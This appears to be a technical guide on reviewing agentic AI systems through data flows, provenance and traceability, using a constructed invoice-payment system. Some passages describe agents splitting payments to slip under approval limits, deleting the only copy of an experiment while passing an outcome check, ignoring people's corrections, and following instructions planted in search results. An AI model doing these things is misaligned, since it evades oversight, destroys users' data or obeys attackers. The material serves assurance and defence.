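# Assessing the Design of Agentic AI Systems Through Data Flow and Traceability

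## What the reviewer is asked to judge

An agentic AI system is software in which one or more language models choose and carry out steps towards a goal, using tools, stored memory and other agents. Companies use such systems to write code, answer customers and handle office work. A single-model tool sends an input to one model and returns the output to a person, who decides what to do with it. An agentic system changes other systems directly and can update a database or send money, sometimes before a person has checked the action.

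An organisation that wants to rely on an agentic AI system may ask a reviewer independent of its builders whether the evidence supports the builders' claims. The reviewer's job is to provide assurance, which is confidence in a stated claim, based on evidence other people can examine. In its catalogue of security controls, NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes this work as obtaining "relevant and credible evidence" and drawing conclusions from it about trustworthiness and risk. NIST also expects organisations to weigh the effort against the benefit.

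The claim has to be specific enough that a reviewer could show it to be false. A reviewer can test "no payment above $5,000 leaves without a person's approval", but there is almost nothing to test in "the system is safe". Good results alone don't prove the claim, because a run that skipped a check can still produce a correct payment.

### The parts of an agentic system

There is no generally accepted definition of an AI agent, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). A workable definition for a review is a language model that runs in a loop, each time choosing a step, acting through a tool and reading the result. The agentic system is that loop plus the instructions, tools, memory, controls and logs around it, and the people who approve actions.

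Suppose a company builds a system that reads and pays supplier invoices. An orchestrator directs three agents, one to read the invoices, one to check them and one to pay them.

| Part | What it is | In the invoice system (constructed) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model that takes in text and produces the next step or answer | One commercial model, which drives the orchestrator and all three agents |
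| Instructions | Standing text from the builders that sets an agent's role and limits | "Compare the bank account on the invoice with the one on file" |
| Context | All the text the model receives at one step, including instructions, retrieved documents, memory and tool results | For the checking agent: its instructions, the invoice details and the search results |
| Memory | Information the system stores and puts back into a model's context later | Shared notes on suppliers, which all three agents can read and the checking agent can write |
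| Tools | Functions an agent can call to read from or change another system | Email inbox, supplier database, an outside company-search tool, payment interface |
| Orchestrator | The component that divides a task, assigns the parts to agents and passes results between them | Receives each new invoice and directs the three agents |
| Controls | Access rights, automatic checks and human approvals | A rule in ordinary code that holds any payment above $5,000 until a person approves it |
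| Logs | Records of actions, decisions and interactions | Separate logs for the orchestrator, the agents and the payment interface |

Connection protocols are shared formats for the data sent between these parts. For example, the Model Context Protocol standardises how agents communicate with tools, and the Agent2Agent Protocol standardises how agents communicate with each other.

IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, the range of actions its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy, the freedom it has to decide how to reach a goal. The distinction is useful because the two require different evidence. A reviewer establishes the action-space from the permissions. If the reading agent's inbox tool can send email, then sending email is in the agent's action-space, even if its instructions forbid it. Autonomy depends on the instructions and on how closely people are involved, and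 both are harder to determine.

The invoice system follows what IMDA calls the supervisor pattern, in which one agent coordinates specialists. (In a sequential pattern, each agent's output becomes the next one's input, and in a swarm, the agents work at the same time and hand tasks to each other.) One reason to use specialists is that the builders can set each agent's tools and permissions separately. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber security agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, also recommends distinct roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator".

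Guidance differs on whether such a system should pay invoices at all. The same agencies advise organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and a system that can send money does not fit that description well. IMDA treats payments as a normal use, and its examples of steps that a person approves include a payment above a preset amount. Someone will often have decided to let the system pay invoices before the reviewer sees it.

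### One invoice, from inbox to payment

In this constructed run, a supplier called Northgate Paper sends an invoice for $7,400.

1. An email arrives in the accounts inbox with a PDF attached. The orchestrator picks it up and assigns it to the reading agent.
2. The reading agent opens the email and the PDF through the inbox tool, and their text enters its context. It returns the supplier's name, the invoice number, the amount, the due date and the bank account.
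3. The orchestrator passes these details to the checking agent, which looks up Northgate in the supplier database and compares the account on file with the account on the invoice. They match.
4. The checking agent sends Northgate's name to the company-search tool, which another firm runs. A page of text comes back, according to which Northgate is registered and trading.
5. The checking agent reads the shared notes on Northgate, finds nothing unusual and adds a note that this invoice passed.
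6. The orchestrator receives the result and directs the payment agent to pay. The payment agent submits a payment of $7,400.
7. Because the amount is above $5,000, the approval rule holds the payment. An accounts manager receives a short summary, which the orchestrator has written, and approves it.
8. The payment interface sends the money and returns a confirmation number.

The manager in step 7 approved a summary and may never have opened the invoice. This is easy to miss on a diagram that labels the step "human approval".

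Suppose Northgate calls three weeks later to ask where its money is. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar case, in which several agents collaborate on a task such as approving payments and the outcome is wrong. Because each agent worked within a limited scope and the logs are fragmented, it is hard to determine which component or design choice caused the error. The reviewer's job is to determine, preferably before Northgate calls, whether the company could answer its question.

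### Data flow, provenance and trace

A data flow is data moving from one component, store or person to another. Step 4 contains two data flows, one sending Northgate's name to the search firm and one returning a page of text to the checking agent's context. A data-flow map shows all the components, stores and outside parties, and the flows between them, in a diagram and a table.

Some flows on the map cross a trust boundary, where data passes between parties or components that the organisation trusts to different degrees. The search firm is outside a trust boundary, and so is anyone who knows the address of the accounts inbox. There are also boundaries inside the system, for instance between the reading agent, which handles text from strangers, and the payment agent, which can move money.

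Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from and what was done to it. The full provenance of the bank account in step 8 would lead back through the payment agent and the orchestrator to the reading agent, the PDF and the sender's address, and would include the comparison with the supplier database. The handling matters as much as the origin here, because a language model rewrites text as it passes it on and can change a digit between the PDF and the payment.

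A trace is the linked record of the steps of one run. The word predates agents, and one of its meanings in the ISO/IEC/IEEE (2017) standard vocabulary of systems and software engineering is a record of a program's execution, showing the sequence of instructions or the values of variables. For the invoice system, a record at that level would explain very little. The steps worth recording are what entered each model's context, what the model returned, which tools the agents called and who approved what. The entries also have to be linked. If the orchestrator, the agents and the payment interface each keep a log, those logs form a trace only if a shared identifier ties together the entries for Northgate's invoice.

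A trace records one run and all the data in it. Provenance is the history of one piece of data, which may span many runs. A reviewer needs both. For example, if the note from step 5 influences another Northgate payment in six months, the trace of that later run will contain the note, but only the note's provenance will link it to this invoice.

### Two standards for traceability

A new edition of ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, *Systems and software engineering*, the standard for software life cycle processes, appeared in April 2026. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) quotes the standard's definition of traceability, which is about how far one can link two or more "logical entities" to each other. The definition singles out entities where one is the predecessor of the other, and its examples are requirements, system elements, verifications and tasks.

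"Logical entities" is a broad term. One definition in the 2017 ISO/IEC/IEEE vocabulary covered only products of the development process, such as a requirement and the design that meets it. The newer wording doesn't exclude an invoice and a payment, but the examples all come from development, and a builder could satisfy the definition without recording a single run. In the invoice system, the builders might link the requirement "a person approves payments above $5,000" to the code that holds such payments, and link that code to a test it passes. Those links are useful because they show why the rule exists and that someone tested it, but they don't identify who approved the payment to Northgate.

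NIST's design principle of accountability and traceability, SA-8(22), requires security-relevant actions to be traceable to "the entity on whose behalf the action is being taken". This adds three things to the 12207 definition.

- It covers what the system did in operation, so links between development documents are not enough.
- It fixes where the link has to end. A log entry stating that the orchestrator directed the payment agent relates an action to its predecessor, which fits the 12207 definition, but the link stops at a piece of software. NIST wants actions associated with system entities "and ultimately with users".
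- It sets conditions on the record. The system has to identify the entity uniquely, record the relevant sequence of actions, and protect the audit trail from unauthorised access and changes.

NIST adds that least privilege, giving each component only the permissions it needs, makes tracing more precise. If the orchestrator and all three agents used the payment interface under one shared account, the interface's log would contain only that account's name, not which component made each request.

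The NIST principle still leaves out the data. If the bank account on Northgate's invoice had been a fraudster's and the checking agent had missed the difference, a record could satisfy SA-8(22) by linking the payment to the accounts manager and the company, with every action in order, without showing that the account number came from a stranger's PDF. A reviewer therefore needs to define traceability more broadly, as the degree to which one can link an action to the data, decisions, components and authority that led to it. Even under this definition, a fully traceable payment can be unjustified.

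### Design, configuration and runs

The reviewer has three things to compare: the design as documented, the system as configured and the runs as recorded.

ISO/IEC/IEEE define a design as a specification of "system elements and their relationships", complete enough for someone to build from. For the invoice system, that means the data-flow map, the list of tools and permissions, and the approval rule. Together they describe what the builders intended, and they may be out of date.

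The deployed system includes its configuration as well as its source code. Azarang lists what determines how such a system behaves: source code, model version, instructions, retrieval configuration, tool definitions, runtime configuration and environment. Most of these can change while the source code stays the same, so a review of the code alone can miss a change that affects behavior. The reviewer needs a baseline, which the 12207 standard defines as a formally approved version fixed at a specific time.

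Fixing one may be harder than it sounds. Azarang surveyed the documentation of 47 software delivery platforms and found none that by default records an identifier computed from the contents of this whole set, which would change whenever the set did. Sixteen of the 27 model-serving and agent platforms record numbered versions by default, but refer to them through pointers that can move from one version to another. Platforms may behave differently from their documentation. Still, a reviewer who finds the same version label in the design document and on the running system should check that both refer to the same contents.

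The runs as recorded are the logs and traces, the approvals, and the confirmations from outside systems such as the payment interface.

A gap is a data flow that is not on the map, or a link between an action and its causes that nobody can show. Many gaps come to light as a mismatch among the design, the configuration and the runs. Two constructed examples:

- The design document sets the approval limit at $5,000, but the deployed setting is $50,000. The $7,400 payment to Northgate would then go out with no approval behind it.
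- According to the map, only the checking agent writes to shared memory. The log of one run contains a note from the reading agent.

Other gaps produce no mismatch between the design, the settings and the logs. Suppose the shared memory contains the note "Northgate has changed banks, new account confirmed". The design never required the system to record who wrote a note, no setting makes it do so, and the logs contain nothing about it, so nobody can establish where the note came from. Comparing the three won't reveal this gap, so the reviewer has to start from an action and ask for each of its causes.

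Such gaps occur in practice. Azarang describes a pipeline that approved the release of an AI system based on its test evidence. The field identifying what had been tested was empty in all fourteen evidence records, and the only remaining identifier named a runtime slot that was the same for two different releases. The pipeline's own checks missed the problem. An outside instrument detected it from the pipeline's published files, and the repair took less than a week.

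Sometimes a comparison is impossible. Azarang also examined 15 public software projects that had adopted tools for attestation, meaning signed statements of how a release was built. Seven published releases containing only source code, with no built files to check the statements against. Of the seven projects that could be measured, five did what their configuration declared and two fell short. This is a small sample of conventional software, seen only from the outside, but a reviewer of agentic systems should expect the same three results and report "could not check" separately from passes and failures.

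### The order of the review

The review begins with the map of data flows, because flows missing from the map will not be examined. The reviewer follows untrusted and sensitive data from sources such as the inbox and the search tool to the points where it can do harm, such as the payment interface. The reviewer then establishes on whose behalf the payment agent acted and through which grants of permission. These steps produce a list of links that the records should contain, and the reviewer checks whether the system records them. Next, the reviewer picks individual runs and tries to reconstruct them from the records alone. The reviewer judges the gaps last, when it is known which of them lie on a path to a payment.

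## Why agentic systems are harder to assure than single-model tools

Suppose the company had instead bought a single-model tool that only summarises invoices. A clerk gives it Northgate's PDF, reads the summary and makes the payment. A reviewer could assess this tool by comparing its summaries of a few hundred past invoices with the originals and reporting an error rate. The model might still misread an invoice that it read correctly the day before. But every test has one input and one output, and a bad summary can't lead to a payment unless the clerk acts on it.

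In the invoice system, each step's output becomes part of the next step's input. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) argues that this loop creates problems that a model producing a single answer does not have, because errors can accumulate over iterations and some actions are irreversible.

### Five mismatches with classical testing

Software engineers usually test a program in layers. Unit tests cover single functions, integration tests cover the connections between components, and regression tests check that a change has not broken something that used to work. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) lists five assumptions behind these methods that hold less well for agentic systems. Its account of classical testing is simplified, and good practice is often more careful.

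One assumption is that repeating a test gives the same result, or a predictably equivalent one. The summariser's wording varies from run to run, but a clerk can still see whether the amount is right. In the invoice system, the actions can vary too. Given the same invoice twice, the checking agent might compare the bank accounts the first time, but skip that step the second time, go straight to the company search and report success. Mirto and colleagues call this the determinacy mismatch and propose defining which variation is acceptable. For the invoice system, the rule could be that the account comparison comes before any payment, with the other steps in any order. The reviewer would then count how many of several hundred repeated runs meet this rule.

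The decomposition mismatch arises because classical testing assesses a system using evidence about its components and a limited set of interactions between them. The summariser has hardly any interactions to test. In the invoice system, the reading agent might return the due date as it appears on the invoice, "03/04/2026", meaning 3 April. The checking agent might then read it as 4 March. Each agent could pass its own tests, and Northgate would still get its money a month early.

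A good summary is fairly easy to specify, because the supplier, amount, due date and account must match the invoice. "Refer anything suspicious to a person" is much harder to turn into a test, which is the specification mismatch. Even an exact rule can miss its purpose. If payments above $5,000 require approval, the system could still pay Northgate's $7,400 without approval by splitting it into two payments of $3,700. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report by the Australian Gradient Institute, gives a similar hypothetical example, in which one agent splits large orders into purchases of $9,999 because another has required approval above $10,000.

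Agents have met their specifications and still done harm. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building a software project. It cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The run passed its outcome check and counted as solved.

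The environment mismatch concerns everything outside the software. A summariser's environment is little more than the PDF, while the invoice system also depends on the inbox, the supplier database, another firm's search pages and a manager with limited time. A test copy of the search tool that always returns the same page can't show what happens when the firm changes its pages or someone plants instructions in one. Reid and colleagues recommend moving in stages from simulation to an isolated test environment, then a small pilot, then full deployment with monitoring. They add that a pilot often has more human oversight than full deployment, which can hide problems. For example, a manager may read every payment request when the pilot produces ten a day, but may not when full deployment produces two hundred.

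Finally, classical testing aims to establish correctness before release. If nobody changes the summariser's model or instructions, last year's test results still describe it reasonably well. The invoice system, however, has a memory in the form of shared notes. These are almost empty during testing, but six months later they hold hundreds of entries, some of them wrong. The same invoice can then produce a different outcome with no change to the code or model. Mirto and colleagues therefore want builders to state in advance which changes invalidate earlier evidence. Reid and colleagues take the strict view that rewording an agent's instructions or adding a tool effectively makes it a different agent for testing purposes.

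Mirto and colleagues identified the five mismatches by synthesising literature, not by measuring deployed systems. One reviewer screened 4,767 unique records and 49 further candidates and kept 262 papers. Nobody checked a sample of the rejected papers, so the screening error is unknown. The reviewer labelled 105 of the 262 papers as mainly about agents' behaviour and only 14 as mainly about whether evidence stays valid over time. A second reviewer, who labelled the same papers independently, counted 104 and 10.

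These counts measure the volume of research and not its quality, which the study did not appraise. They suggest that builders will often have benchmark scores to offer, since 97 of the 105 behaviour papers contributed a benchmark or scoring method, but will have much less published work to draw on when a reviewer asks whether last year's tests still apply. The settings also matter, since 175 of the 262 papers used simulated environments and 54 used real ones.

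### Channels, paths and compounding errors

Agentic systems are harder to assure partly because they have more channels to check. Suppose the company adds a fourth agent to answer suppliers' questions, which makes five components including the orchestrator. If all five can message each other, each has four possible recipients, so there are 5 × 4 = 20 directed channels. If the agents can exchange messages only with the orchestrator, there are eight. Every channel can carry a mistake, an outsider's instruction or sensitive data that should not have been sent. Shared memory adds indirect routes, because a component that writes a note can influence every component that reads it.

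The number of possible paths grows faster than the number of channels. An agent with four options at each of six steps can take 4⁶ = 4,096 different paths, and a seventh step makes that 16,384. These counts are only a rough guide to how much testing is needed. They include some impossible paths, since the payment agent cannot pay an invoice that no agent has read, but they treat a payment to the right account and a payment to the wrong one as the same option. Even running every path once would not be enough, because a path that succeeds once can fail on a later run.

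Small error rates also compound. If each of fifty steps succeeds 99% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that all fifty succeed is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. For a run of eight steps, like the one that paid Northgate, it is about 92%. To get all fifty steps right 95% of the time, the builders would need about 99.9% reliability at each step. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* sets out a model based on the same assumption, in which an agent's half-life is the task length at which its chance of success falls to 50%. At 99% per step, the half-life would be about 69 steps.

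The 61% figure depends heavily on errors being independent across steps. If errors cluster, in the extreme case one run in a hundred goes wrong at every step and the other 99% are free of errors, though each step still succeeds 99% of the time. At the other extreme, two errors never occur in the same run, so fifty steps with a 1% error rate spoil half of all runs. A 99% success rate per step is therefore compatible with anything from 50% to 99% of runs being free of errors.

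The evidence suggests that agents' errors cluster. Rahman and colleagues studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. Where they had labels for every step, a step was roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong when the previous step was wrong. This may be partly because several steps of a hard task go wrong for the same reason, but an agent's own mistakes also seem to contribute. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models the plan and the knowledge they needed for a long task, so the models only had to carry it out. The models made more mistakes when their earlier mistakes were in the context. Larger models had the same problem, but letting a model reason before it answered reduced it.

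Because errors cluster, the chance of an error-free run is higher than 61%, but the runs that do go wrong are worse than a single error would suggest. Rahman and colleagues found that agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs in which they had made a mistake. Recovery depended on the task and on feedback from the environment. Software engineering agents recovered more often because coding environments return error messages that expose mistakes. A payment interface gives much less useful feedback, since it may return a confirmation number even when the money goes to the wrong account.

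The 61% can also be too high, because the 99% may come from tests of each step on short, correct inputs. In a real run, step 40 receives whatever the previous 39 steps produced, along with a much longer context. Multiplying step-level success rates gives a starting estimate, but the reviewer should ask for results from whole runs.

### Why tests of separate agents do not add up to a test of the system

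Even if the reading, checking and payment agents each pass thorough tests, the system as a whole may not work. As Reid and colleagues write, "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". They describe six ways in which agents that work separately can fail together. Three of them arise mainly in decentralised systems, where agents can reinforce each other's errors, misjudge what other agents know, or pursue conflicting goals. The other three apply directly to agents under an orchestrator.

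In a cascade, one agent makes an error and the others build on it. Reid and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical manufacturer whose forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K units". The purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, the planning agent rearranges the factory, and the logistics agent books trucks. These three agents do their jobs properly, and a test that gave each of them correct inputs would find nothing wrong.

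Agents can also misinterpret each other's reports. In another hypothetical case, an agent managing an electricity grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning that it is no longer about to fail. An agent that writes public announcements takes "stable" to mean "repaired" and invites residents to use power normally, which overloads the substation. The invoice system could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the checking agent reports "Northgate verified" after confirming that the company exists, and the payment agent is instructed to pay any verified supplier. The report is accurate and the payment agent follows its instructions, but the money goes to a bank account that nobody has verified.

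The third problem is that agents built on the same model tend to share its weaknesses. Suppose the builders add an agent that rereads each PDF to check the amount. If the reading agent gets 1 amount in 100 wrong, and the new agent misses 1 in 100 of those errors, only 1 amount in 10,000 will still be wrong after the check. But the same commercial model runs all the agents. If an unusual invoice layout misleads that model every time, the second agent will repeat the first one's mistake, and the error rate could stay close to 1 in 100, up to 100 times what multiplying the two error rates would suggest.

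Reid and colleagues don't estimate how often any of this happens, and their examples are hypothetical. Some evidence from real runs appears in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a report by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources that summarises a follow-up study by the Gradient Institute. The report describes a case from a public experiment in which several agents shared a file system. One agent referred to a contact list that did not exist, and another created an empty file whose name implied 93 contacts. The rest treated the file as proof that the list had existed and spent their effort trying to recover it, although people repeatedly told them it had never existed.

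In that experiment, the agents had the correction but did not act on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern among 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, something contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The researchers used a language model to annotate the runs. They studied only failures, so the figures don't show how often agents catch each other's errors. The figures are still a reason not to assume that a later agent will notice an earlier one's mistake.

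More agents can help in some designs. Reid and colleagues note that several agents voting on an answer can correct individual errors if the errors differ. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources publication recommends structured handoffs, in which agents pass each other defined fields instead of free text. Separate fields for "company registered" and "bank account matches" would make the misunderstanding over "verified" much less likely. The reviewer can also test the agents together by putting a wrong account number into the reading agent's output and checking whether anything later in the run stops the payment.

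### Delegation chains, fragmented logs and unmonitored tools

When the summariser makes a mistake, the record to examine contains only one invoice, one summary and the name of the clerk who relied on it. The Australian Signals Directorate and five other national cyber agencies explain in their May 2026 guidance why such a record is harder to obtain for an agentic system.

Agents can start secondary tasks, create other agents and delegate work through chains that the operators can't always see. Suppose the checking agent fails to find Northgate in the supplier database and creates a new agent to search for it under other names. The payment now depends on an agent that isn't in the design document. If the orchestrator's log contains only "supplier found", the reviewer can't tell from it that the extra agent existed.

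The agencies recommend unified audit logs for all interactions between agents, which would address the fragmented logs in their example of an erroneous payment. But they also warn that long reasoning chains and large contexts produce huge logs, often repetitive and loosely structured, that are hard to extract anything useful from. If every agent logs its full context at every step, the text of Northgate's invoice may appear dozens of times, and the one line in which the account number changed is easy to miss.

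Tools carry out many of an agentic system's actions, but they may operate outside what the organisation monitors. The company can record that the checking agent sent Northgate's name to the search firm and received a page of text, but not whether the firm kept the name or where it got the text. According to the agencies, a faulty tool could leak data without anyone noticing, and a compromised agent could use a tool to leak it deliberately.

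The guidance supports these points with hypothetical scenarios and gives no figures on how common they are. The reviewer can still find out whether most of the points apply to a particular system by asking whether its agents can create other agents, whether its logs share an identifier, and which tools the company's own records stop at.

### Can existing software practice do the job?

Agentic systems are still software, so existing security practice and integration testing might seem enough to assure them. The cyber agencies agree with much of this argument. They call AI systems "fundamentally IT systems" and advise organisations to secure agents within their existing frameworks, using familiar measures such as access management, continuous monitoring and incident response. Mirto and colleagues also concede that several of the mismatches they describe are old. Engineers have long tested distributed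 software whose behaviour varies between runs and control systems that act on out-of-date readings.

In one respect, an agentic system is easier to examine than a single model. A tool call is a discrete event with a name, inputs, a time and a result, and ordinary code can log it. If the invoice system skips the account comparison, the reviewer can see that the database call is missing. A model's internal computation has no comparable record. If the summariser leaves out a late fee, the log contains only the invoice and the summary. In 2025, Reid and colleagues described the methods for analysing internal computation as largely underdeveloped, and warned that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the computation behind an action.

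Ordinary controls can also let a reviewer check a particular claim without examining every path. If the payment interface applies the $5,000 approval rule to every request, the rule covers all 4,096 paths, and the reviewer can test it with payments of $4,999, $5,000 and $5,001 without running a language model. The reviewer still has to confirm that payments cannot reach the bank by another route.

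The sceptic's argument is weaker where the right result depends on what a text means. Wang and colleagues identify three familiar engineering problems that take a different form in agents, and all three affect payments.

- **Retries.** When a payment request times out, a conventional program can safely resend it with the same key, so that the bank recognises the duplicate and pays once. An agent writes the request afresh. If it puts "Northgate Paper Ltd" where it first put "Northgate Paper", a key computed from the text no longer matches, and the bank may pay twice. The builders can prevent this by having ordinary code compute the key from the supplier's record and the invoice number.
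- **Stored data.** An integrity check can confirm that nobody has altered the note "Northgate has changed banks", but it can't confirm that the note is true.
- **Recovery.** Restoring the system to an earlier state doesn't bring back money it has already sent, and agent frameworks often keep no record of which outside actions have taken effect. A restored agent may then repeat a payment.

Integration testing is also limited because it checks that two components follow an agreed interface. When one agent's instructions are sentences written by another, there may be no precise agreement to check. Mirto and colleagues point out that such interfaces can change silently. For example, a new model version might use "verified" more loosely, and no component would report an error.

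Existing practice is therefore essential, and it may be enough for a claim that ordinary code enforces, such as the approval limit. It is not enough for "the system pays the right supplier", because that depends on how several models handle text that the builders did not write. The cyber agencies place agents within existing security frameworks, but in the same guidance they call traditional component-level analysis "insufficient" and recommend methods that examine the whole system. One of these is System Theoretic Process Analysis, which looks for hazards in how components control each other.

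### What a fixed workflow removes

Builders can avoid some of these difficulties by giving the models fewer choices. In a fixed workflow, ordinary code sets the order of the steps, and a model does only the work within each step. The company could replace the orchestrator with a short program that always calls the reading, checking and payment steps in that order. Five components in a line have four channels instead of 20, and a program that never branches has one path instead of 4,096.

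| Mismatch | What a fixed workflow removes | What remains (constructed examples) |
|---|---|---|
| Determinacy | Variation in which steps run and in what order | The reading step may return a different amount for the same PDF |
| Decomposition | Unplanned messages and newly created agents | A wrong amount from the reading step passes to every later step |
| Specification | Doubt about whether a required check will run | Doubt about what counts as a suspicious invoice |
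| Environment | Unexpected choices of tool | The search firm's pages change, or contain planted instructions |
| Time | Drift in the order of steps | Outdated notes in memory and new versions of the model |

Errors also compound in fixed workflows. Fifty steps that each succeed 99% of the time are equally reliable whether they were fixed in advance or chosen by an agent, although a fixed workflow may need fewer steps. Reid and colleagues list error cascades among the failures that fixed workflows share with agents. Mirto and colleagues add that errors in an early stage can pass unnoticed into later ones, and that a workflow with a fixed order can't change course when something goes wrong. If Northgate's invoice arrives as a photograph that the reading step can't handle, an agent might find another way to read it or ask the supplier for a new copy. A fixed workflow will stop or carry on with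 bad data unless its builders planned for that case.

The company could use an agent for only part of the system. The agent could decide how to investigate an invoice that fails a check, while ordinary code makes the payment using the account number from the supplier database. No model could then change the account number before it reaches the bank. The reviewer would still have to examine who can change the database.

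## Mapping the data flows and checking the map against the running system

The reviewer needs a data-flow map to find out who can change the supplier database and what else could affect a payment. The builders usually draw it because they know the system best. The reviewer then has to check it against the running system.

### The data-flow diagram

The visual part of the map is a data-flow diagram. *Introducing the Cyber-Physical Data Flow Diagram to Improve Threat Modelling* (2026) lists its four kinds of element:

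- processes, which transform data and can be any running code
- data stores, such as files and databases
- external entities, meaning people or software outside the builders' control
- data flows, the arrows that connect the other three

In the invoice system, the agents are processes, the shared notes are a data store and the search firm is an external entity.

Software designers developed the data-flow diagram in the 1970s as part of structured analysis, a way of describing what a business needs from a program before anyone writes it. Tom DeMarco, who helped popularise the diagram, paired it with a data dictionary that defines the data on the arrows. A data-flow map still includes the diagram, with a table in place of the dictionary.

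Security specialists later adopted the diagram for threat modelling, which means studying a system's design to find possible attacks. In Microsoft's STRIDE method, for example, analysts check the diagram's elements for six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The diagram is better at showing flaws in the architecture than mistakes in the code. It can show that the payment agent reads notes that another agent writes, but not that a program compares only the last four digits of two account numbers.

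The notation doesn't show decision rules, loops or the order of events. This matters little when code determines which arrows the data follows, but an agent chooses at run time. An arrow from the checking agent to the search firm could stand for a search on every invoice or on one in fifty. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025), which covers threat modelling for a network-monitoring agent, makes a similar criticism of the established methods STRIDE and PASTA. STRIDE assumes fairly fixed system boundaries, and PASTA assumes fixed data flows.

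The diagram also treats everything on an arrow as data. Conventional threat models separate data flow from control flow, which concerns the instructions a program executes. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) argues that an agent can't separate the two, because it receives instructions as data and data often contains instructions. For example, a page the search firm returns could include a sentence that the checking agent follows as an instruction.

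Extra labels make up for some of this. *An Extensible Framework for Architecture-Based Data Flow Analysis for Information Security* (2024) labels data with properties such as sensitivity and works out which labels pass from one element to the next. Labels for untrusted data work the same way. *How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis* (2024) concludes from an experiment that annotations don't make the diagrams less accessible. A reviewer could ask the builders to mark which flows occur in every run, which an agent chooses, and which bring free text into a model's context.

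### Drawing the map

The order of the steps matters, because each one depends on the one before.

1. Fix the scope. The invoice map starts at the accounts inbox, ends at the payment interface and describes one approved version of the system. It covers everything that can influence a payment, including parts that the finance team never sees.
2. List the components, the data stores, and the people and companies outside the system. For each component, ask who runs it.
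3. Draw each flow as its own arrow. Reading from an internal store takes one arrow. Looking something up with an outside company takes two, because the query itself discloses data.
4. For each arrow, record the data, its purpose and direction, where the recipient stores it and for how long.
5. Mark the trust boundaries. It is easier to do this last, when all the senders and recipients are on the page.

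For the arrow from the checking agent to the search firm, the table entry might be "supplier's name; to confirm that the company exists; outgoing; stored by the search firm; retention unknown". "Unknown" is useful because it gives the reviewer something to follow up, whereas a blank could mean either that the firm keeps nothing or that nobody asked.

Real maps are often larger than the invoice example. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) maps a small company's system that reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and writes market reports. The diagram has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 2 external entities and 27 data flows. The analysis covers only the parts that use AI and the flows in and out of them. This saves work, but a reviewer who does the same could miss a conventional program that changes the data on its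 way to a payment.

### Flows of personal data

Purpose, storage and retention matter most when a flow contains personal data. Invoices often include some, such as a sole trader's name and bank account.

The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, published a report on agentic AI in January 2026 and announced it in *AI'll get that* (2026). The ICO's *Introduction* states that reports in this series are not guidance or formal regulatory expectations. The report is based on desk research, interviews and scenarios, so it identifies risks without measuring how common they are.

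In the chapter *Data protection and privacy risks*, the ICO warns that agents may exchange information in ways people can't see, and that opaque tool calls make it harder to know what data a system uses and where it makes decisions. Staff may also create agents for a single task and delete them soon afterwards, which makes oversight harder. A mistake about someone in an agent's memory can affect many later decisions.

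People in the UK have a legal right to see the personal data an organisation holds about them and to have errors corrected. The ICO expects complex data flows to make both harder. One of its examples is a lettings company whose system judges a prospective tenant using incorrect information. If the system has collected data from many sources and drawn its own inferences, the original error and everything that followed from it may be difficult to find.

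The organisation is still responsible. One of the main findings in the ICO's summary is that a system's design and architecture affect how data protection law applies. The ICO also lists connections to databases that a task doesn't need as a sign of poor implementation.

A reviewer can test the map with a correction request. Suppose a sole trader asks the company to correct a note saying she once sent a fraudulent invoice. The builders use the map to list every place that may hold the claim, such as the shared notes, the logs and the model vendor's servers. The reviewer then searches the stores that the company controls, including a few that aren't on the list, and asks the outside companies what they keep.

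### Possible flows and observed flows

An agent that chooses its data flows at run time normally chooses among the tools and connections it has, and the builders can list those before the first run. The reviewer can therefore ask in advance for a map of possible flows, which includes everything that the permissions and connections allow. A map of observed flows includes only what happened in a particular set of runs.

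Showing that something cannot happen requires the map of possible flows. For example, a thousand clean runs would not establish that no text from a supplier's email can reach the payment agent unchecked. Before release, the map may be the only evidence available, because the system has no real runs to observe.

Other claims depend on what the agents do in practice. The company might claim that it sends the search firm only suppliers' names. If the search tool accepts any text, the checking agent could also send a bank account number, and the map of possible flows would be the same whether or not it did. The reviewer can learn what the agent sent only from the records of past searches. The reviewer can also use observed flows to see how often something happens and decide what to examine first.

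If the permissions are broad, the map of possible flows has an arrow from almost every component to every other, and the reviewer should treat that as a finding about the permissions. One practical way to handle the crowding is to put both maps in the same diagram, with solid arrows for intended flows and dashed arrows for flows that are possible but not intended.

### Flows that are easy to leave out

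Builders tend to draw the flows they designed. Many other flows come from the agent framework, a vendor or the agents themselves. The table lists eight kinds of these, with a question for the builders about each.

| Flow | Constructed example | Question that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly of the context | The orchestrator's context includes the subject lines of incoming emails | For one step, what was the full text the model received, and where did each part come from? |
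| Memory writes and later reads | A note about one invoice influences a payment six months later | Who can write to this store, and which later steps read from it? |
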